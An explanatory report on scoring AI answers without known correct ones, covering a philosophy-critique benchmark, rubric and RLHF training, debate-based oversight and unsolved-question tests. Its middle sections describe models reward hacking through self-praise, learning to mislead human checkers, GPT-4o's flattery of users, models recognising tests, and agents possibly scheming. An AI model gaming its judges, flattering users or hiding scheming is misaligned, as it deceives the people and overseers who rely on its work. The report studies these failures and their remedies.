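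Claude Opus 4 overrated the worthless critique of Aunt Dahlia's argument by 0.9 overall, by 0.9 on centrality times strength, and by 1 on correctness. Its loss was therefore 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.73, compared with its average of 0.24 across the dataset. If the expert rates a critique's clarity below 0.5, meaning it is too unclear to follow, only the overall and clarity gaps count toward the loss.

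Scores also depend on the prompt the model receives. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) used the weighted loss on 747 critiques, but with its own prompt because the original had not been released. Its scores before and after training can be compared with each other, but not with the published results.

### Whether the experts agreed

To test the ratings, Cooper and colleagues chose 52 critiques of 19 positions at random. Four people rated all 52, a fifth rated 43 and a sixth rated 23, without seeing each other's ratings. They then discussed them for seven to eight hours over two meetings. They were told to change a rating only because of a point about the texts, never just because other people disagreed. The table shows how far each set of ratings was from the average of everyone's final ratings, using the weighted loss:

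| Ratings | Distance from the final average |
|---|---|
| The six raters' first ratings | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| The six raters' final ratings | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 |

The comparison favors the humans because the average includes their own ratings. People in long discussions can also come to agree out of fatigue or deference, whatever their instructions. But Emery Cooper, who had rated nearly all of LMCA, rechecked most of her ratings before the meetings, and this alone reduced her distance from the final average from 0.123 to 0.077. She could see the best language models' ratings while rechecking, but thought they helped much less than looking again did.

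A comparison outside the test avoids the shared average. On 209 critiques that both Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld rated, his ratings differed from her first ratings by 0.139 on average, and GPT-5's differed from them by 0.208. The TASTE researchers, by contrast, agreed barely more often than chance when they first compared research proposals. The measures are too different to compare exactly, but rating a critique requires less guesswork than predicting whether a research project will work.

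Most of the large disagreements shrank until no two raters differed by more than 0.3. In one case, raters came to agree closely on a critique's strength even though they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was true. Many of the early disagreements arose because raters read a text differently or had different ideas about how much detail a critique needs to refute something.

Three disagreements remained large. One concerned the claim that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. The critique's objection was that it is odd to call a person unfree to walk if their government removed their legs at birth, but not if they were born without legs. Overall ratings ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on how convincing the raters found this comparison.

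Another position was that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary. The critique was that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Raters scored the critique from 0.13 to 0.70 because they disagreed about whether anyone who proposed forced relocation must already have taken that right into account. In the remaining case, the raters interpreted the text differently and continued to find each other's interpretations implausible.

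### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

By August 2026 LMCA had grown to 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. It makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which Cooper and colleagues use to compare leading models. ACCoRD, a consistency benchmark, and DTBench make up 20% each. DTBench has 407 multiple-choice questions that have correct answers. They cover how to reason when someone can predict your decision or when you are dealing with near-copies of yourself. Another 130 questions ask which theory of rational choice a model favours, but these don't count towards the score because they have no agreed answers.

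The index uses a correlation instead of the ranking loss. According to Epoch AI, which republishes the results, a model's LMCA score is 100 times the correlation between its overall ratings and the average of the experts' ratings. Halving all of a model's ratings wouldn't change the correlation, so cautious ratings bring no advantage. But the correlation compares critiques across different positions as well as within the same one, so a model can raise its score by detecting that some positions are easier to attack than others.

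Because the experts' ratings are noisy, Cooper and colleagues estimate that an ideal judge would score about 85 on LMCA. An ideal model could score 100 or very nearly 100 on the other two tests, so the ceiling for the index is about:

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

On 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest LMCA score, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1 points. Claude Fable 5 scored lower, although it was Anthropic's best model on many other tests and Opus 5 had answered the questions that Fable 5 refused. Scores had risen at a roughly steady rate since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expected LMCA to start losing its ability to distinguish the best models in about a year. DTBench was already close to that point. According to Epoch AI, Fable 5 answered 98% of DTBench questions correctly, compared with 40% for random guessing.

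### Testing the thesis

Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques in the 2025 dataset and 1,445 of the 1,461 in the 2026 version. The 2026 version has 2,140 ratings in total, so more than half of its critiques can have only one. Her team points out that other people rated hundreds of the same critiques, and that their ratings were much closer to hers than any model's were. This is good evidence that her ratings aren't arbitrary, but the people who checked them were mostly her colleagues. She, Oesterheld, Chi Nguyen and Alex Kastner all work on the project at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They may share standards that a philosopher from another tradition would reject.

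Cooper and colleagues accept that different raters might have produced different results. A shared background didn't prevent every misunderstanding. One of the positions is a blog post by Oesterheld, and there was still debate about what its main conclusion was.

The 2025 paper measures agreement on critiques but not on conclusions, so it can't show how much easier critiques are to judge. A more informative study would have philosophers from rival schools independently rate the same critiques and estimate how likely each conclusion is to be true. If they agreed much more about the critiques than about the conclusions, the thesis would have passed a hard test.

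Some critiques can't be rated without taking a side. If a position depends on the existence of God and the critique is that God doesn't exist, rating the critique's strength more or less means deciding the dispute. The disputed assumption can be harder to see, as in a critique of the position that choosing an embryo because it will become a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The critique relies on the view that an act is wrong only if it makes some particular person worse off, and the deaf child would otherwise never have existed. Many people find this view attractive, but it has some strange consequences. A rater has to decide whether to judge the critique by how plausible the view seems at first or to count the known arguments against it.

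In reply, Cooper and colleagues say that disputed conclusions caused much less disagreement between raters than different interpretations did. They add that writing out more of a position's background would settle many of these cases, because raters would know which arguments to take as given. That helps with the embryo example. But counting disagreements can reveal a disputed conclusion only when the raters themselves disagree about it. If none of them believed in God, they might agree perfectly about a critique of a religious argument, even though their ratings depended on their atheism.

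### Sharing the rater's standards and recognising the author

On the critique about freedom and legs, Cooper's overall rating was 0.35, while the other three experts gave 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. A model that answered 0.70 would have agreed with most of the experts, but the 2025 rankings compared models with Cooper alone, so its answer would have counted as a large error. The 2026 index averages the experts' ratings, which helps only where there is more than one. A model can also lose marks by reading texts more generously than the rubric allows. When a position is ambiguous, raters should give most weight to the plausible reading on which the critique does worst.

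A model could also do well by recognising who wrote a critique. In the 2025 dataset, critiques by language models were disproportionately weak, and long critiques by the researchers were almost always strong. Raters couldn't see the source, but they could often guess it. Cooper and colleagues warn that a model might use these differences to score well without understanding the arguments, for example by marking down anything that sounds like a chatbot.

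Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model, made the opposite mistake and overrated some bad critiques. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports its scores for 100 critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower. The model gave at least 0.9 to 29% of those written by language models and 10% of those written by people. Fluent, confident writing may have raised its scores. But the team had picked some of the model-written critiques because earlier LLM judges disagreed about them or overrated them, so their flaws may have been harder to detect.

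When the team had the critiques rewritten in different words, Qwen's ratings hardly changed, so it wasn't reacting to particular phrases. But rewording can leave other clues to the author, such as the order of the points or the amount of detail in each. A stricter test would include many more strong critiques by models and weak ones by the researchers, so that guessing the author would no longer help Qwen rate them.

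A model that rates every critique correctly may still be poor at reaching conclusions. Cooper and colleagues think that evaluating arguments helps people make progress on the questions themselves, because people normally use arguments to make up their minds. LMCA doesn't test whether using arguments this way leads people to better answers. Someone deciding whether to accept utilitarianism has to weigh the objections against each other and against the problems with every rival theory, but LMCA only involves rating objections one at a time.

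## When models are trained on the score

Developers use scores to train models as well as to evaluate them, and training changes a model in whatever way raises its score. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question, a judge or a program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This encourages good answers, but it also encourages answers that scored well because the judge made a mistake in their favour.

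### How selection picks out errors

Suppose a developer uses a judge to score 16 draft answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The drafts' true quality and the judge's errors are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. The winning draft will score about 25 points above average, but on average only about 12.5 of those points come from better quality, and the rest are judge error. With 1,000 drafts, the lead grows to about 46 points, and half of it is still error.

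When quality and error both follow bell curves, error's share of the lead is:

error variance / (quality variance + error variance)

Halving the standard deviation of the judge's errors would cut this share from 50% to 20%.

The winner in this example is still better than the average draft, though by half as much as its score suggests. Training can do worse, because it changes what the model writes. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split a judge's score into three parts:

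score = true quality + bias + noise

A model can learn to exploit a consistent bias in a judge's scores, which researchers call reward hacking. It can't do this with noise, because noise changes from one answer to the next. If a judge gives extra marks when the model describes its answer as thorough, the model can learn to do so every time, long after it can no longer improve the answers themselves.

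A common training method, GRPO, can magnify a small bias. It compares each answer with the others that the model wrote for the same question:

advantage = (answer's score − group's average score) / group's standard deviation

Suppose four answers are equally good, but one praises itself and the judge gives it 0.52 and the others 0.50. Its advantage is 1.73, and would be the same if the judge had given it 0.90, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap.

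### Training on human approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developer then trains the chatbot to score well with the reward model.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether this makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They paid 35 experienced readers to check the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students with programming experience to check the programs, with ten minutes for each. Training raised the evaluators' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the models were right.

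On questions that the models got wrong both before and after training, evaluators approved more of the wrong answers after training. For stories, the share approved rose from 41% to 65% with a reward model built for the task, and from 47% to 70% with one based on Chatbot Arena votes. For programs, it rose from 30% to 48%. The story model had learned to invent more convincing evidence. The programs had become harder to read, so evaluators relied on a few simple tests, which the faulty programs often passed.

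A later check of the code weakened these findings. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training cut each story off after about 480 tokens, although the stories averaged 5,000. GPT-4o rated the remaining text insufficient to answer 86–88% of the questions. The reward models were given none of the story text. Wen's team replied that human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either, but Chandna and colleagues point out that those judges had other help.

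They re-ran the version based on Arena votes, using full stories and a newer model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again, the newer model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or re-run the other two versions.

The original experiment is therefore poor evidence about ordinary chatbot training. But its faulty set-up resembles training on questions about 2040. The model can't find the answers and the judge can't check them, so the model can learn little except how to sound right.

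OpenAI had a related problem with ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes to memory and training data. The company thinks these changes together weakened its main reward, which had kept flattery in check. This early assessment does not separate the effect of each change.

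OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. The update did well on the standard tests, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured flattery. The small group of users who tried the update liked it, but users' approval is a poor way to tell whether training has made a model too eager to please. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to block releases over such doubts in future, even when user tests look good.

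### Training on rubrics

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) extends reinforcement learning to subjects where a program can't check the answer. A language model reads a question and a reference answer, then writes a list of weighted criteria, labeling each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. Leaving out something essential, such as a safety check, invalidates an answer. The method needs a good reference answer, which is difficult to supply when nobody knows what a good answer would contain.

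To see what such training teaches, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small Qwen model on medical and science questions. They kept a panel of three leading models out of the training. Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and counted how many of these the whole panel rejected:

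| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21% throughout | 19–28% throughout |

GPT-4o-mini, the less accurate judge, increasingly gave credit for things the answers did not do. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, in almost the same proportions. They gave full credit when an answer met only half of a two-part requirement, or implied a claim without making it. They also accepted statements that were merely on the right topic.

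A better judge did not make up for a faulty rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues asked a panel of three judges to compare medical answers from the original model with answers from the one trained using GPT-OSS-120B. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.1 points for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual correctness, 1.1 for relevance and 2.9 for conciseness.

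About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 9% penalised faults or checked that claims were true. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. As training went on, the answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. This doesn't prove that the balance of the rubrics caused the decline, and the panel's verdicts without rubrics are still language models' opinions. But such judges usually favour long answers, so that bias is unlikely to explain why the panel preferred the original model's shorter ones.

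Real judges have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a model has exploited. Wang and colleagues added biases one at a time, raising the score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as certain words or self-praise. Their small model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight tests. When they trained it to follow instructions, it began exploiting a bonus for certain words at about step 116 and a bonus for self-praise at step 478. The model seemed to find a bias sooner when the favoured feature already tended to appear in good answers.

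After training with the self-praise bonus, the model's score on a separate test of following instructions fell from 31.7 to 23.7. Training without a bonus raised it from 31.7 to 33.3. An evaluator who used only Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, would have missed the drop, because the self-praising model's score there rose slightly, from 10.3 to 10.5.

### Training on outcomes and consistency

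Real outcomes, such as election results, are a safer reward because a persuasive answer can't change them. In 2025 Benjamin Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on prediction-market questions that had already resolved. It became about as accurate as OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time, and its calibration improved greatly.

Even with a proper scoring rule, the training method can reward overconfidence. Suppose an event is 70% likely, and a model makes two forecasts, 70% and 100%. If the event happens, the 100% forecast has the better Brier score by 0.09. If it doesn't, the 70% forecast is better by 0.51. On average, the honest forecast comes out ahead:

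0.3 × 0.51 − 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.09

But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so with two forecasts the better one always gets an advantage of 1 and the other −1. The 100% forecast is better seven times out of ten, so its average advantage is 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4, and training pushes the model towards certainty. A tournament that gives its only prize to the forecaster with the best score creates a similar incentive. In 2025 Michael Bereket and Jure Leskovec found this overconfidence in models trained to predict the results of biological experiments, and fixed it by leaving out the division.

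A model can also learn from faults in the questions. Questions written from old news reports mostly resolve yes, so the model could improve its score by learning to predict yes more often. If outcomes leak, training would reward it for remembering or finding answers instead of forecasting them.

Developers cannot yet train a model on what happens in 2040, so they have to use questions that resolve sooner and hope that the skill carries over to longer-range forecasts.

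Training can reward consistency without waiting for outcomes, but a model could easily get that reward by learning to answer 50% to almost everything. ArbitrageForecaster's corrections had already shown that more consistent forecasts are not necessarily more accurate. In 2025 Sheikh Shafayat and colleagues trained models on mathematics by rewarding whichever answer a model gave most often to the same problem. Accuracy improved at first, because common answers tend to be right, but the reward could also favour confident wrong answers.

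### How much the remedies help

Developers can track a model's progress with a better judge that plays no part in the training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models using GPT-4o-mini as the judge and checked them every 20 steps with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much. On medical questions, both judges' scores rose at first. Claude's score peaked at 31% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. Claude may be biased too, but a fixed bias could not make its score fall while GPT-4o-mini's rose.

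Yang and colleagues also tried changing the rubric during training. At each step they ignored a random 30% or 50% of the criteria, using the same selection for every answer to a question so that the comparison stayed fair. A trick that satisfied one criterion would then no longer earn credit every time. The table gives Claude's scores for the largest model they trained:

| Criteria ignored | Medicine: best score | Medicine: steps 400–600 | Science: best score | Science: steps 400–600 |
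|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Ignoring half the criteria raised the later science score by 7 points, but the model still ended well below its best. Using the whole rubric and stopping training at the peak would have helped more, giving a science score of 67.5.

Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words. If three criteria ask for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out only 12.5% of the time (0.5³), so the model can usually still earn credit for the same trick. Yang and colleagues got better results when they grouped similar criteria and dropped them together.

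Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to decide when to stop training without an outside judge. They show the model the rubric, have it write answers, and compare the probability of those answers with and without the rubric. As the model learns the rubric's criteria, the two probabilities converge. When they stop converging, training has probably stopped helping. This measure correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's rubric scores during training, but it can't show that the rubric's criteria are wrong.

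Using a more accurate judge from the start also helped. With GPT-OSS-120B instead of GPT-4o-mini, the loss in overall quality, as judged without rubrics, shrank from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

Fresh human ratings can correct a reward model that wasn't trained on the kinds of answers a chatbot has learned to give. In 2022 Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had people compare answers from their latest models, and about once a week they retrained on the new comparisons. When they kept the amount of data the same, people preferred the model trained partly on new comparisons to one trained only on older ones. This shows that the model got better at pleasing people, but new ratings can't correct mistakes that raters don't notice.

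### Automated research and undetected errors

Bowkis and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI agents that do safety research. They imagine each generation of agents helping to decide whether the next is safe to use. The agents and human researchers would combine many studies into one estimate of the chance that the new system is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues its own goal. The argument assumes that the agents doing this research are not scheming themselves. Their work could still contain serious errors, because people trained them to produce research that reviewers approve of.

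Human researchers also make mistakes and want approval, but training puts much stronger pressure on an agent's work to look right, so the errors that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to check for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a test file "scheming_test.py", revealing its purpose to the model being tested. Agents can produce far more work than people can read carefully, and some of their arguments may eventually be too hard for people to follow.

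Combining the studies creates a separate risk, even if each is sound. Suppose each of ten studies has a 20% chance of missing that a system is scheming. If their failures are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million (0.2¹⁰). But if all ten rely on the same assumption about how models behave, and there is a 5% chance that it is wrong in a way that makes every study miss the scheming, the chance that they all miss it is at least 5%. Agents built from the same model are especially likely to share such assumptions. In most sciences, researchers would find the mistake through later experiments, but here they might discover it only after a dangerous system had been deployed.

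Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, had already made a more hopeful case in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). He argues that people only need to build a model that is as good as they are at safety research and that they can trust to do it, rather than make a superintelligence safe themselves. The model could eventually solve that problem if people could. They could still read and understand its work, because the model would be at a human level in their own field.

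Leike also thinks researchers can measure much of the work. Anthropic has one AI agent try to provoke bad behaviour in a model while another judges the result, and by this measure its models improved considerably over six months in 2025. A model that recognises the test might behave well only during the test. Anthropic found and removed training data that had made Claude Opus 4.5 more likely to recognise tests. The final model recognised tests less often and behaved better, which is some evidence that the improvement was real.

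For research that is harder to measure, Leike suggests refining a rubric until agents can't easily exploit it, or training them on examples of good research judgment. Agents could also try many ideas, keep the most interesting results and repeat those studies several times. Repeating a study would expose lucky results, but agents that share a false assumption could reach the same wrong conclusion each time. Refining a rubric requires someone to notice what it leaves out. In medicine, judges working without the rubrics could see that the answers had become worse, but reviewers may not be able to see such a decline on the tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

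Leike admits that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite working on them for much of 2025. He doesn't think this has to delay automation, partly because decisions that depend on research taste take very little of the team's time. But a decision's importance has little to do with how long it takes. Researchers might decide in an afternoon whether ten studies justify releasing a model, and if they decide wrongly, good engineering in those studies won't make up for the mistake.

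## Testing the scoring methods themselves

Evaluators can test a scoring method before relying on it by using questions whose answers they know. They hide the answers from the judges, have the judges score responses as usual, and check whether the correct responses got the high scores. JudgeBench did this for language models that compare two answers, and Qiu and colleagues did it for peer prediction.

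A good result can mislead if the judges would have found the right answers anyway, so researchers also record how the judges do without help. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching, which uses tasks where a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Ordinary people try to reach the right answers with the model's help, and experts supply the hidden answers. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an early experiment in which people who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone, and better than they did unaided.

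### Debates between AI systems

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue for opposing answers while a less capable judge decides which is right. They expected it to be harder to lie convincingly than to expose a lie. Researchers can test this by assigning one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is right half the time.

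Early tests of debate had mixed results. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer hard reading questions. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that debates between stronger models also helped weaker AI judges who could not see the text, though some of the benefit came from debaters quoting it. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues added tasks such as mathematics and programming. Debate beat consultancy on all of them, but when the debaters had no private information, it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

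People with strong opinions are a harder test. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims about the disease. Debates between two copies of GPT-4o raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single adviser, their accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

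The single adviser was persuasive even when wrong. It convinced 75% of people who had started out wrong to switch to the right answer, and 51% of people who had started out right to switch to the wrong one. Their stated confidence afterwards had a Brier score of 0.335, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. After debates, the score was 0.231.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used a newer debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and less familiar subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Judges chose between a true and a false statement, before and after reading the arguments. About half of the human judges began with a false belief about the general subject. The table shows some of the results:

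| Judge | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, voting after debate with confident votes counting more | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes in the second and fifth rows were not statistically significant. The people who read debates had started below 50%, the score expected from guessing, so they had more room to improve than those with a single adviser. With about 100 people in each condition, the final nine-point gap between the two groups could be due to chance.

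Carro and colleagues also had AI judges discuss each debate before giving a final answer. In panels of three copies of one model, outnumbered judges that were right gave up the right answer 26% of the time, while outnumbered judges that were wrong adopted it 18% of the time. Panels that mixed different models showed the opposite pattern. Discussion among copies of one model can therefore spread a mistake, and the panel will look more certain afterwards because its members agree.

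### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Differences between critics and judges may explain why AI judges benefit so unevenly. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solved a programming problem or visual puzzle, and a critic said whether it agreed with the solution. A weaker judge, which could see the whole problem, then decided whether the solution was right. In three of five pairings of models, the critic improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 points on a scale that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. The critic made no difference in the other two.

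In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less for itself when it had a critic. With one pair of GPT-OSS models, the judge's own checking supported 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic and 16–31% with one. Further rounds of argument added almost nothing beyond the critic's opening statement.

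Weak judges may also do better if the advisers cooperate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had advisers work through their disagreements step by step. The weakest judge did 6.3 points better with this method than with debate, but two stronger judges did 3.7 and 2.8 points worse.

All these experiments tested judges on arguments from models that had not been trained against those judges. A method can pass such a test but fail once a model learns what the judge rewards. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems using a weaker Gemini model as the judge. They kept the answer key out of training and used it only to measure accuracy.

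When the judge saw only the solutions, the model's reward kept rising after its accuracy had peaked at 72.6% and begun to fall. When another copy of the model criticised each solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed there much longer. Training directly on the answer key reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between that and the judge alone. The stability matters more than the small gain in peak accuracy, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

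The critic also needed a length limit. In early trials, it wrote long critiques and won almost every debate because the judge favored long arguments. The researchers prevented this by capping critiques at 150 words, though that also left less room for a careful objection.

### Recognising a flaw and naming it

A judge may reject a bad solution for the wrong reason, and a test that records only accept or reject would count this as a success. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) collects long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an invented language, with expert notes on the errors in the flawed ones. A judge has to say whether a solution is flawed and, if so, identify the flaw.

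On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o recognised flawed solutions about as well as o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, but was much worse at finding the first error. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the testing method is now more useful than their scores.

Some of the tasks were also hard for experts. On medical questions chosen mainly because an earlier GPT-4 had got them wrong, a clinician accepted 92% of the correct answers but rejected only 44% of the flawed ones. The clinician's criticism matched the recorded criticism for 34% of the flawed answers tested. Almost every model did better than the clinician.

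Programmers reviewing arguments about whether a piece of code worked had more trouble finding faulty reasoning when the conclusion was correct. Their explanation of the fault matched the recorded explanation 60% of the time when the argument reached the wrong verdict, but 26% of the time when it reached the right verdict for bad reasons. Some mismatches may have been different descriptions of the same fault, but people who grade reasoning should expect to miss more faults when they agree with the conclusion.

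An answer key needs testing too. For 97 of the 319 medical questions, neither of two clinicians chose the official answer. The clinicians or the key may have been wrong, or British and American practice may differ. Recchia and colleagues left these questions out of their results because a judge who disagreed with the key might have been right.

### From checkable questions to uncheckable ones

Hidden-answer tests are useful here only if a method that works on checkable questions also works on uncheckable ones. This assumption is very hard to test directly. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that people by definition struggle to evaluate the tasks for which they need these methods.

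Peer prediction scores tracked accuracy well in mathematics but hardly at all in the humanities, so an evaluator who had tested the method only on mathematics would have badly overestimated it. Elasky and colleagues say they have not tested their hypothesis that a critic could help with research proposals or experimental designs. They advise checking beforehand that the critic is better than the judge, which also requires questions with known answers.

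One reason for doubt is that errors in mathematics and programming often leave evidence that is easy to check. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) relies on this by counting an answer as correct unless a critic can demonstrate a specific error, such as a counterexample or an invalid step. Eight models wrote 352 mathematics questions and answered each other's. Other models voted on each alleged error, and people with advanced degrees decided when the vote was not unanimous.

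The resulting ranking correlated at 0.82 to 0.85 with the models' results on three mathematics competitions that have answer keys. It hardly changed when GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than most of the models tested, settled the disputes instead of people. But the eight models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, so almost any sensible test would have ordered many of them correctly. Some wrong answers also survived. According to GPT-5.4, about 4% of pairs of surviving answers to the same question contradicted each other, so at least one answer in each of those pairs had to be wrong.

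Marro and colleagues leave open whether the method would work for ethics or policy. A critic can show that an argument for vegetarianism relies on a false claim about farming, but no short demonstration would oblige a neutral judge to agree that the argument gives too much weight to animal suffering.

Evaluators can reduce their reliance on the assumption by testing a method on subjects that differ in how easily people can check the answers. If the method does steadily worse as checking gets harder, they should expect it to do worse still on moral questions. They can also score answers to open questions now and wait for some of those questions to be solved.

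### Questions nobody has solved

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) took the second approach in *UQ*. They started with about three million unanswered questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, and chose 500 that had attracted attention for at least two years. Most are about mathematics and science, but some are about history or the title of a half-remembered story. Language models screen each proposed answer, and experts then check the ones that pass.

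The main screening procedure uses o3 to check whether an answer addresses the question, look for errors of fact and logic, and then judge whether the answer is correct and complete. The procedure runs every check several times, and an answer has to pass them all.

Nie and colleagues first tested several procedures on 500 answers to questions from the very difficult test Humanity's Last Exam, without giving them the answer key. About 13% of the answers were right. The o3 procedure passed 34% of the right answers and 11% of the wrong ones, so just under a third of the answers it passed were right. A stricter version that required two models to agree raised this share to 40% but passed only a quarter of the right answers.

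Weaker procedures also ranked models unreliably. Each of four models came first under at least one procedure, and only the strongest procedure agreed with the true order. On unsolved questions, an evaluator would not have the true order to check the rankings against.

Eight models tried the unsolved questions, and answers to 144 of the questions passed the screening. By September 2025, experts had checked answers to 91 of these questions and confirmed answers to ten. Many of the other answers cited references that did not exist, which the screening had missed.

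Ten out of 91 is well below a third, but the screening may have worked just as well as before. If only 3% of the answers to unsolved questions were right, and the screening passed right and wrong answers at the same rates as on the exam, the share of passed answers that were right would be:

(0.03 × 0.34) / (0.03 × 0.34 + 0.97 × 0.11) ≈ 9%

Wrong answers are also easier to refute than right ones are to confirm, so the answers experts had checked probably included a disproportionate number of wrong ones. A screening procedure that is useful on an exam can therefore pass mostly wrong answers on harder questions, even if it distinguishes right answers from wrong ones equally well on both.

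In June 2026 the project's leaderboard, UQ's *About Unsolved Questions*, still showed ten solved questions. GPT-5 had the highest pass rate in the screening, at 17.6%, but no confirmed answers. The page listed no model newer than 2025, so it did not show how current models would perform.

### What economists learned from surveys

Economists have long had to judge answers without knowing the correct ones. For example, no market price exists for a cleaner river, so they can't use one to measure its value to the people who live nearby. In stated-preference surveys, economists describe a policy and its cost and ask people how they would vote. They then test whether the answers change when they should.

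*Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) adapted these tests to language models. The researchers gave six models a published survey about water quality in the basins of the Upper Mississippi, Ohio and Tennessee rivers. Each model advised a four-person household on whether to vote for a policy that would cost the household between $20 and $3,000 a year for five years. The researchers varied the improvement in water quality, the area and the household's income, and collected 16,200 votes.

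Support should fall as the price rises. For a household with an income of $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended voting yes every time in the first round of tests, even at $3,000, and GPT-4o mini did so 87% of the time at that price. Of the two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 recommended yes at $3,000 in 0% of cases and GPT-5.6 Terra in 8%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o responded to price for a distant watershed but hardly at all for the household's own.

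The value should also depend on how much the policy delivers, which economists call scope. Cleaning up a region that contains the local watershed and is about 25 times larger should be worth at least as much as cleaning up the watershed alone. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o put a lower value on the region in five of eight comparisons. The two newest models passed every comparison that could be scored. No model gave a lower value for a richer household in any of 69 income comparisons, though many values for the richest household were above the $3,000 limit.

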